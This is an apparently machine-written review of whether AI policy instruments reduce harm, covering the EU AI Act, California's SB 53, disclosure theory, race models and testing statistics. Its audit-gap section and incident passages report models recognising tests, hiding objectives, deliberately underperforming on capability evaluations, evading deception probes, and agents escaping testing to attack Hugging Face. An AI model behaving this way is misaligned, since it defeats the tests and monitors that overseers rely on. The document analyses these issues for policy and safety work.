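# Do current AI policy instruments reduce risk? The evidence on oversight, transparency, capability testing and continuous evaluation

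## The four instruments and what it would take to show that they work

AI policy instruments are the rules and programmes with which governments and companies try to make harm from artificial intelligence less likely or less severe by changing how people build or use it. These harms range from the everyday (a hiring program that marks down women) to the catastrophic (a model that helps someone build a biological weapon). Current law relies mainly on four instruments: oversight, transparency requirements, capability evaluation and continuous evaluation. Governments have quickly come to depend on them, but how much harm they prevent is still largely unknown.

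In *A systematic review of regulatory strategies and transparency mandates in AI regulation*, Sloane and Wüllhorst (2025) reviewed 129 enacted and proposed AI regulations from 2016 to 2023, nine in ten of them American. They found that lawmakers treated transparency, in a broad sense that includes audits, human review and adversarial testing, as the central means of reducing harm. Sloane and Wüllhorst deliberately did not examine whether transparency does reduce harm.

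Oversight covers two different activities. In human review, a person checks an AI system's output and can override it, as when a caseworker looks over a benefits decision that software has proposed. In external oversight, a regulator or outside auditor inspects the company that develops or uses the system. The European Union's AI Act provides for both, but external oversight has gone further. Since August 2026 the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, has held enforcement powers over companies that supply general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), these powers escalate from demanding documents, to evaluating a model directly or through independent experts (with access to source code if needed), to requiring a company to fix, restrict or recall the model.

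A transparency requirement is a duty to disclose information about an AI system to the public, to users or to a regulator. For example, the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that Article 50 of the AI Act requires a chatbot's supplier to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. The article also requires suppliers of systems that generate text, sound or images to mark the output in a form that software can detect, and anyone who deploys a deepfake to disclose that it is one.

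A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous. The AI Act requires these tests for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among the dangers that suppliers of these models must address.

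Continuous evaluation means repeated testing, monitoring and incident reporting throughout a system's development and use. Under Article 72 of the AI Act, suppliers of high-risk systems (those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, or built into regulated products) will have to monitor them after sale according to a written plan. Nobody has had to do this yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law called the Digital Omnibus, gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the plan, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

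### What the AI Act and SB 53 require

The AI Act entered into force in 2024 but applies in stages, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now runs to August 2028. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the first American state law on the safety of the most capable models, falls in the middle of that period.

| Date | Law | What starts to apply |
|---|---|---|
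| 2 February 2025 | AI Act | First bans on harmful practices |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act | Duties for suppliers of general-purpose models |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 | The whole law |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act | Enforcement against those suppliers; Article 50 disclosure |
| 2 December 2026 | AI Act | Bans on systems that make sexual deepfakes without consent or child abuse material |
| 1 January 2027 | SB 53 | Yearly state reports on incidents |
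| 2 August 2027 | AI Act | Deadline for general-purpose models sold before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act | High-risk duties for AI inside regulated products |

All suppliers of general-purpose models in the EU must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. If a model carries systemic risk, its supplier must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission did not enforce these duties for the first year, but it can now fine a company up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

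The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Christoph thinks the Office has far too few staff for its mandate. He cites the group Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for general-purpose models alone.

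The high-risk rules are the part of the Act most concerned with everyday harms. They were due to start in August 2026, but legislators postponed them because the technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were behind schedule.

SB 53 is much narrower because it deals only with catastrophes. It took effect in January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) sets the threshold at a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as the model helping with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision.

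The law binds frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and it identifies them by computing power: more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A model trained with less falls outside, however capable it is. (A state agency must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition.) Developers with revenue above $500 million a year carry the heaviest duties:

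- They must publish a safety framework, a policy stating which capabilities trigger which safeguards, and then comply with it.
- With each new model they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part.
- They must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months.

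Every frontier developer, large or small, must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term covers a few kinds of grave event. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that maximum is 0.2 percent of revenue.

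SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds, tests and safeguards, and then requires them to follow what they chose. An earlier version would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, but the enacted text does not. New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups these with California's as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

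### From a rule to less harm

Laws like these can reduce harm through the information they make companies produce. For that to work, the rule has to cover the risk, the companies it binds have to comply, and the information has to be accurate. Somebody, whether a regulator, a customer or an engineer inside the company, then has to act on it, and the action has to reduce the harm. If any one of these conditions fails completely, the law doesn't reduce harm by this route.

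Some invented numbers give a feel for how fast the losses add up. Suppose a rule covers 80 percent of the cases in which harm would otherwise occur. Companies comply in half of those, the information is accurate 70 percent of the time, someone acts on it half the time, and the action prevents the harm half the time. If the links are independent of one another, the share of harm prevented is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.07

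or 7 percent. None of the five links looks scandalously weak, and yet 93 percent of the harm goes ahead. Perfect compliance would only double the figure, to 14 percent. Even if lawmakers got everything a disclosure law can directly demand (full coverage, full compliance, wholly accurate information), the result would be 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent, because someone still has to do something useful with what they learn.

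The weakest assumption is that compliance, accuracy and harm are independent of one another. In a hypothetical case, half the companies are careful, with a compliance rate (the share of those bound by a duty who meet it) of 90 percent and accuracy of 90 percent. The other half are careless, with 10 percent compliance and 50 percent accuracy. Average compliance and accuracy are still 50 and 70 percent. If both groups cause the same amount of harm, the answer rises to 8.6 percent, because the companies that report are mostly the ones that report accurately. If the careless group causes four fifths of the harm, it falls to about 4 percent. So average compliance can look respectable even when the companies causing most of the harm rarely comply with the law.

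The chain is a simplification in other ways too. A company that must publish a test result may fix the model first, which reduces harm even if no reader acts on the disclosure. A reassuring report could also make users less careful. And 7 percent may be worthwhile if the rule costs little to implement or the harm is enormous.

Existing laws have already run into problems along the chain. On coverage, Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that California said a 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises a similar doubt about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing. Compliance is easier to study, and researchers have measured it for New York City's Local Law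 144, which requires audits and disclosures for automated hiring tools.

SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. But a developer's published summary can be honest and still wrong if the tests behind it are misleading. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, found it increasingly common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Dangerous capabilities could then go unnoticed until after release.

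California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send it, but SB 53 gives it no power to halt a model. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, which makes it hard for customers or journalists to respond to a particular report. The EU's AI Office has more formal power to act, since it can order a recall. Whether a recall or an extra safeguard prevents the harm depends on the technology and on whether someone has already copied the model or found a way around the safeguard.

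### Counting reports, decisions and harms

Evaluators can measure a rule's effects at different stages. Output measures count what the rule directly produces, such as reports filed. Behavioural measures record whether anyone made a different decision. Outcome measures record harm avoided, which is the laws' purpose and the hardest of the three to measure.

There are plenty of figures on what these instruments produce. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and the European Commission lists more than 180 organisations that have signed its code of practice on AI-generated content. Both numbers could grow without anyone becoming safer. Christoph worries that the AI Act as a whole could similarly yield paperwork that meets the legal requirement but contains no usable safety information.

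Bengio and colleagues also give an example of companies changing their behaviour. Several released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is better evidence than a count of frameworks because a capability evaluation informed a decision. But it supports testing more than it supports laws about testing, since SB 53 was not yet in force and the EU could not yet enforce anything.

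Incident totals are hard to interpret as a measure of outcomes. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will send the state legislature yearly anonymised figures on critical safety incidents. If the total rises, models may have become more dangerous, or developers may have become better at noticing and reporting incidents.

Proving from any of these counts that a law worked requires knowing what would have happened without it, and this counterfactual is very hard to observe for AI laws. By early December 2026, the AI Office had held its powers for four months and SB 53 had been in force for eleven. The few frontier developers offer much the same models everywhere, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with. According to the findings at the start of SB 53, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so a framework published in 2026 might well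 have appeared without the law.

A few more years of data also won't show whether a law reduces the risk of a rare disaster, even if the reduction is large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2 percent a year and a law halves it. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is then 0.98⁵, about 90 percent, if the law does nothing, and 0.99⁵, about 95 percent, if it works. Five such years would favour the law by odds of only 1.05 to 1, and reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 295 years without a catastrophe. This is why near misses and changed decisions matter so much in arguments about frontier models. Discrimination in hiring happens often enough to count, so the obstacles there are getting the data and finding a fair comparison.

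### The evidence dilemma

Legislators face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", because AI systems improve rapidly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly. Acting early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

California's answer goes by the name "trust but verify". The phrase comes from an expert report on frontier AI policy that the state's governor commissioned, and Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented SB 53 as building on it. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a study by thirteen writers for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, spells out the reasoning. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the law trusts them to design their own risk management and obliges them to disclose the evidence behind it. Public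 bodies then check the claims, and what they learn informs the next law. On this view SB 53 is partly a research instrument, and could earn its keep by teaching legislators something even in a year when it prevented no harm at all. (The two documents are not fully independent witnesses. Stephen Clare and Scott Singer worked on both the Carnegie study and the International AI Safety Report.)

The verifying half looks thin so far. SB 53 requires disclosure but not an outside check, and apart from whistleblower reports, the state mostly receives the developer's own summary of risk. The state moved to fill this gap in November 2026, when *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set out proposals for baseline standards written by the state, compulsory independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns. The evidence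 behind the proposals was a run of incidents in which models escaped from testing and attacked outside platforms. The Hugging Face break-in was an incident of this kind, and it did not trigger SB 53's reporting duty. It is therefore hard to give the law's own evidence-gathering much credit for the proposals, even if the approach was designed for a light law to give way to a heavier one as evidence accumulates.

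The other half of the dilemma, that early rules are hard to undo, looks less serious in Europe, where EU legislators changed the timetable for the high-risk rules before those rules had applied. The change delayed the rules for stand-alone systems by sixteen months, which removed any protection they would have given in that time and postponed finding out whether they work.

AI has no long record of outcomes, so the case for or against the four instruments has to rest on partial evidence. Theory and controlled experiments can show whether a step by which an instrument is meant to reduce risk can work. Compliance studies, the record of tests and deployed systems, and incident reports provide evidence on whether it has worked in practice. Older regulated fields have long outcome records, but applying them to AI relies on analogy. Where there is nothing to count, the only evidence is expert estimates.

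## What theory predicts about inspection, disclosure and testing

Theory can show the conditions under which a law would prevent any harm. For some AI rules these conditions are surprisingly hard to meet, mostly because it is difficult for anyone outside a company to tell a safe system or an honest report from one that only looks that way.

### Inspection

Suppose a company can save an amount g by breaking a rule, for instance by skipping some safety tests before a release. An inspector visits with probability p. If the company has broken the rule, a visiting inspector finds out with probability d, and the company then pays a penalty F. Breaking the rule brings a certain gain of g and an expected loss of p × d × F, so a company that cares only about money complies when

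g < p × d × F

Suppose the tests cost $2 million, inspectors visit one company in five, and an inspector has a 50% chance of noticing that a company skipped the tests. Then p × d is 0.1, and the company runs the tests only if the fine exceeds $20 million.

Now suppose the inspector has one chance in a thousand of noticing, because the paperwork looks the same either way. The expected loss from a $20 million fine is then $4,000. Doubling the fine adds another $4,000, which is far less than the $2 million saved. To restore deterrence through the fine alone, legislators would have to set it at $10 billion, which few companies could pay. Doubling d has the same effect on the expected loss as doubling the fine, but a detection rate near zero can rise several hundredfold, and a fine usually can't.

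Even if California inspected every developer and caught every violation, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would not deter a violation worth more than that to the developer. Fines for several violations can add up, though, and bad publicity may hurt more than the fine. The AI Act's ceiling of 3 percent of turnover can deter much larger violations by large companies, even when detection is weak. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €300 million, so if p × d is 0.1, the expected loss is still €30 million.

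California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, looks much weaker. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the statute names no agency to enforce it. Enforcement will probably run through the state's Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. An honest summary can also help a copyright holder sue, so for this law g includes the lawsuits that a vague summary avoids.

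The condition treats p as fixed, but inspectors also respond to what companies do. Suppose a visit costs the agency $50,000, and the agency values catching a violator at $500,000. With d at one half, a visit is worth its cost only if at least 20 percent of companies are violating the rule. If fewer are, the agency cuts back on visits, and breaking the rule becomes profitable again. The violation rate therefore settles around 20 percent, regardless of the fine. Doubling the fine just lets the agency visit half as often. An agency can avoid this outcome by committing in advance to a fixed rate of inspection and keeping to it even when recent visits have found no violations.

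Real companies also have motives other than money, and a whistleblower can raise the chance of detection without an inspection. SB 53's protection for employees who report dangers could therefore matter more than the size of its fine.

### Disclosure

A disclosure law is meant to reduce the need for inspectors by having the public do some of their work. *Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, draws on 18 case studies and describes the intended process as a cycle. The law requires a company to publish information. Users notice the information, understand it and change what they buy or do. The company sees the change and improves its product.

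Users can break the cycle at several points. Fung and his co-authors hold that people act on new information only if it is valuable to them, fits the way they already choose and is easy to understand. The company can also break the cycle by responding in the wrong way. When American food companies had to label sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, according to Shen and colleagues, because over-reporting carried less risk of a penalty than leaving it out. The extra listings don't help people with sesame allergies who want more foods to choose from.

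*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) argues that mandated disclosure is a mistake as a technique. It focuses on the standard notices that lawmakers design for inexperienced people dealing with experts, such as borrowers facing lenders. It grants that these people have a real problem and that more information sounds like a plausible cure, but argues that success takes "an impossibly long series of unlikely achievements". Lawmakers have to pick the right information, companies have to interpret the rule and assemble the data, and readers have to find the information, understand it and use it well. Even small losses at each step add up, as they do along the chain from a rule to less harm.

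This problem is worse because people avoid decisions when they can and put little effort into the ones they make, according to the evidence in Ben-Shahar and Schneider's later book, which Bubb (2015) reviews in *TMI?*. A typical American mortgage closing involves 49 separate disclosure documents, and each new notice takes attention away from the others. Ben-Shahar and Schneider don't expect simpler notices to help much, because a complicated choice stays complicated and lawmakers keep adding requirements. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, his summary of the book, says disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". One harm is that lawmakers may pass an easy disclosure law instead of a better rule.

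If this criticism is right, users may click past the AI Act's chatbot notices without reading them, as they do with terms and conditions. The criticism applies less clearly to a frontier developer's safety framework, which few ordinary users were likely to read in the first place.

Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, agrees with about 85 percent of what Ben-Shahar and Schneider say but objects that they never set a standard for success. He distinguishes "static" disclosures, meant to help buyers choose among existing products, from "dynamic" disclosures, meant to give sellers a reason to improve those products. A dynamic disclosure law can work even if most buyers read nothing, provided the company expects someone who matters to read the disclosure.

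Experts and competitors are the obvious candidates to check what companies disclose. Shen and colleagues want disclosure rules to serve journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can turn a technical document into something the public can use. Competitors have a motive to look for false claims. The juice company POM Wonderful, for example, sued Coca-Cola over how it marketed a pomegranate drink. It also takes only one expert to expose a falsehood. If 200 specialists read a safety report and each independently has a 1 percent chance of spotting a false statement, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. But none of them can spot a false statement about something that nobody outside the company can observe.

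Simple economic models predict that most companies would disclose without a law, because buyers take silence as a bad sign and every seller except the worst gains by disclosing. Bubb notes that real buyers often fail to draw that inference, which leaves a case for requiring disclosure. He rejects a general presumption against disclosure laws and wants evidence for each rule. Fung, Graham and Weil rated six of the eight disclosure policies they studied most closely as at least moderately effective. Bubb doubts that the same share of all disclosure laws work, and the field evidence from food, restaurants and other industries is mixed.

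The paper by Shen and colleagues applies this older debate to AI training data, and its subtitle is "Three Disclosure Fallacies". Each fallacy is the neglect of a gap:

- **Specification:** the law requires information that cannot serve the law's purpose. Somebody who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her personal data needs a way to search the training set for it. No current law provides one, and a general statement that the data include personal information doesn't answer her question.
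- **Enforcement:** nobody can check the disclosure. No amount of questioning a model will reveal whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether the workers who labelled it got the pay that the company reported.
- **Impact:** the information is accurate, but nothing changes. If every good model has learned from copyrighted text, a customer who objects has nowhere else to go.

The specification gap is the most useful of these for lawmakers to understand, because they can close it when they draft a law. Shen and colleagues observe that representative training data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, since developers can correct for skewed data or introduce bias later. A law against discrimination in hiring would therefore do better to require test results for the finished tool than information about its training data. An outside auditor with access to the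 tool could also rerun those tests, which would narrow the enforcement gap.

### Racing

So far the worst that disclosure can do is waste effort or crowd out a better rule. But rivals read disclosures too, and in one well-known model what they learn makes them less careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The model has a handful of variables:

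- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins, where c is its capability and s is its level of safety. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures the enmity between teams. When μ, the range of possible capabilities, is large, skill decides most races and skipping precautions does little to improve a team's chance of winning.

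Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by dropping its own safety just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s. The laggard stays back as long as cutting corners pays no better, so the highest safety the leader can afford satisfies

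s − Δ = (1 − e) × s, which gives s = Δ / e

With enmity at 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, out of a maximum of 1, and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. It would prefer to be more careful, but at any higher safety level the laggard would overtake it by taking more risk. Halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety level to 0.6.

Armstrong and colleagues compare this case with two others, in which teams know only their own capability or know nobody's, not even their own. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

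| Teams | Enmity | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows no team's capability, including its own, has little reason to take risks, because it cannot tell whether they would change the result. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take risks, but a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader takes risks whenever a rival is close behind, even if both are very capable. The ranking of the last two columns can reverse when capability matters little and enmity is low. For example, with two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the risk is 78 percent if teams know only their own capability and 67 percent if they know everyone's.

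In this model the higher score always wins, so even a tiny lead guarantees a win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead lets luck affect the result. It adds a number m, the "decisiveness" of the race, which sets how reliably the leader wins. With a lead of 0.1, a team wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6 and 99 percent if m is 50.

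This changes the conclusion about information. Teams that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and start cutting corners. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6, because the relaxing effect is stronger, and more dangerous when m is above that. Knowing nothing is still never riskier than knowing only one's own capability, though developers can hardly avoid knowing about their own models.

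Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War history. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4, so credible information might have prevented the rush. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, showed the Americans that they were narrowly behind, and they sped up. But the researchers chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases can't test it. Nobody has measured m for AI either. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology nears completion, so the same disclosure could ease a race in its early stages but intensify it later.

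Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. In another extension of the model, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too. When enmity is high, this change raises the risk, because each side bears less of the harm from its own carelessness. The extension fits recent events better than the original model does, because AI models can do damage during testing, before anyone has won, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

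Related models suggest that a race is not inevitable. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement. Both models concern states, which can make bargains that competition law might forbid companies to make.

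These results count less against transparency requirements than the warning about information suggests. The danger in these models comes from knowing a rival's capability, whereas a safety framework mostly reveals a rival's precautions. No team in the Armstrong model sees another's safety level before choosing its own, so the model has no direct bearing on whether publishing precautions helps. Frontier developers also advertise their AI systems' abilities without any law requiring it. The models give more reason for caution about forcing developers to publish the capabilities of unreleased systems. SB 53 has developers send summaries of risks from internal use to a state office, which seems a sensible compromise.

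The race model supports external oversight more strongly than it counts against disclosure. If a regulator could hold every team to a safety level of at least 0.9, the chance of disaster could not exceed 10 percent, whatever the teams knew about each other. But the regulator would need to be able to measure each team's safety level.

### What a clean test record proves

A capability evaluation can prove that a model is able to do something, provided the evaluator rules out that the model had already seen the answer in its training data. If a model breaks into a well-defended computer once, it has that ability, even if later attempts fail. A failed attempt proves much less, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt, an extra tool or another hundred tries.

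Repeated tests can still put a limit on how often something goes wrong. Suppose a model fails on a fraction r of runs, each independent of the others. The chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − r)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance at 5 percent:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small r, ln(1 − r) is very close to −r, so

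r ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n runs produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence.

After 10,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03 percent. If people use the model 100 million times a day, that would mean up to 30,000 failures a day. The true number may well be zero, but 10,000 clean runs aren't enough to rule out 30,000. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 300 million clean runs. If a failure is a rude reply, 30,000 a day might be tolerable, but if it is competent help with a biological weapon, even one a day would be far too many.

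All of this assumes that the test runs resemble real use, which they often don't. Evaluators write the prompts they think of, while attackers search for prompts that work. If failures are ten times as common in real use as in the tests, the upper limit on the failure rate after 10,000 clean runs is 0.3 percent, or 300,000 failures a day. The problem is worse if a model recognises tests and behaves better in them. There is already evidence of tests failing to predict behaviour in real use. Raising the number of runs from 10,000 to a million makes the limit a hundred times tighter but doesn't make the tests more like real use.

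Continuous evaluation deals with the mismatch by monitoring real use directly, but it can miss failures. If a monitor catches a fraction q of failures and raises no alarm over n uses, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/(n × q). For 100 million real uses without an alarm, the limit is about 3 failures a day if the monitor catches every failure, and about 30 if it catches one in ten. Both limits are much lower than 10,000 laboratory runs can establish, though any failure the monitor finds has already happened to somebody.

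### The audit gap

A model might conceal some of the properties that worry regulators most. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that laws now depend on claims that outside testers cannot check. They define the "audit gap" as the difference between the access needed to verify a safety claim and the access that outside verifiers have. Testers can usually question a model and read its documentation, but they can rarely examine its internal workings, and hardly ever its full training process.

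A model with a hidden objective, such as gaining influence over its own training, might behave perfectly whenever it is tested. Its test record would then be identical to that of a model with no such objective, so testers could not tell from the record which one they have. Better questions don't help if the model answers all of them well. Seth and Sankarapu apply the same reasoning to strategic deception and to early signs of loss of control.

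One paper classifies 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks by the access their evidence assumes. Each of the seven it examines most closely has at least one safety claim whose evidence assumes more access than outside verifiers can get. The paper rates SB 53 among the worst. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit for bias, robustness and similar properties, does best because ordinary tests can check most of its claims.

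The argument is logically valid, but only for a model that never reveals its hidden objective in testing. Suppose an evaluator initially sees a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective. If such a model would reveal the objective in testing half the time, a clean record cuts that chance to about 5 percent. If it would never reveal it, the chance stays at 10 percent after any number of tests. Behavioural tests can therefore provide evidence that a hidden objective is absent, but the strength of that evidence depends on how well the model can hide one, which nobody knows. That makes "cannot verify" a fair description, but it doesn't mean the tests are worthless.

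Seth and Sankarapu concede that behavioural tests are often adequate for demographic bias, specified kinds of robustness and narrow limits on capability. Bias is the clearest case, because an auditor can run thousands of real job applications through a hiring tool, change only the applicants' names, and count how often the decision changes. As long as the tool treats audited applications the same way as ordinary ones, the count measures the harm directly.

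The concession about capability is weaker. "This model cannot design a pathogen" is also a claim about absence, and a model that could design one would pass the test if it deliberately underperformed. The type of claim matters less than whether the system can recognise a test and has some tendency to behave differently in one. A simple hiring program doesn't meet those conditions, but a frontier model might, even when an employer is using it to sort job applications.

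Seth and Sankarapu's reading of the law is the weakest part of their argument. None of SB 53's duties requires a developer to prove that its model has no hidden objectives. They infer such a requirement because, they argue, a report about catastrophic risk means little unless the developer can rule those objectives out. Their coding also looks inconsistent, since they list the same kinds of evidence (behavioural tests and documents) for SB 53 and for Article 55 of the AI Act, yet rate the audit gap as closable only for the European rule. They also accept that many of these laws may deliberately require only a documented process because nobody can provide absolute proof. The audit gap is therefore a good reason not to treat compliance with SB 53 as evidence that a model is safe, but it doesn't show that the law fails at what it requires.

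Seth and Sankarapu propose that verifiers examine a model's internal activity, partly with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that look for a pattern such as deception. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. But if only one response in a thousand is deceptive, even a probe that catches 99 percent of them will be wrong about 91 percent of the responses it flags. A developer could also train a model, on purpose or by accident, in a way that stops the probe from detecting deception. Seth and Sankarapu consider this kind of objection the strongest against their proposal, and their answer is to require several independent methods to agree. They think verifiers could already run the simpler checks in secure computing environments on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers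 that make up a model. The full set of checks is not yet feasible for the largest models.

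## Experiments on human review of AI decisions

European law relies on people who can override an AI system to catch its mistakes. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. From December 2027, when the first high-risk rules apply, Article 14 of the AI Act will require suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Suppliers must also enable these reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

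Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and override correct advice. In experiments, researchers can distinguish the two mistakes because they know or control how good the advice is.

### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human review in an experiment with 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, and a longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), gives more of the results.

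The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". As a stand-in for a job, each had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. Each also played a lending game, in which they received 100 units of experimental money (worth €4.30), which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers therefore knew how well every applicant had performed, which employers and banks never know about the people they turn away.

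The researchers then trained two kinds of AI to predict performance. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI did not use gender or nationality.

Finally, the professionals looked at 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair to hire or lend to. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. The AI graded both applicants in a pair, and the professionals were free to ignore the grades. The researchers told those with an AI whether relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The professionals' choices affected their pay. HR participants earned money for each sum that one of their hires got right, and bankers earned what one of their borrowers paid back. The average was €6.00 for HR and €4.40 for banking.

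Without AI, the professionals slightly preferred women. When two applicants were otherwise similar, the woman had about a 54 percent chance of being picked, 4.2 percentage points above even. Italians were slightly less likely to be picked than Germans, at 2.4 to 3.2 points below even, but this gap was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis.

The fair AI removed the preference for women. The generic AI made the professionals less likely to choose Italians. Its effect on the preference for women is less clear because the two accounts differ. The 2024 paper says the preference turned into discrimination against women, while the detailed results in the 2025 report describe only a smaller preference for them. Both plot the effects of the two AIs without giving the numbers. The nationality result is safer to rely on because both accounts agree on it.

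Neither AI had much influence on the professionals. Even when an AI favoured one applicant as strongly as it could, they picked that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. They followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, although Gaudeul and colleagues had predicted otherwise. Afterwards, people who had used the discriminatory AI rated it as no less fair than users of the fair AI rated theirs.

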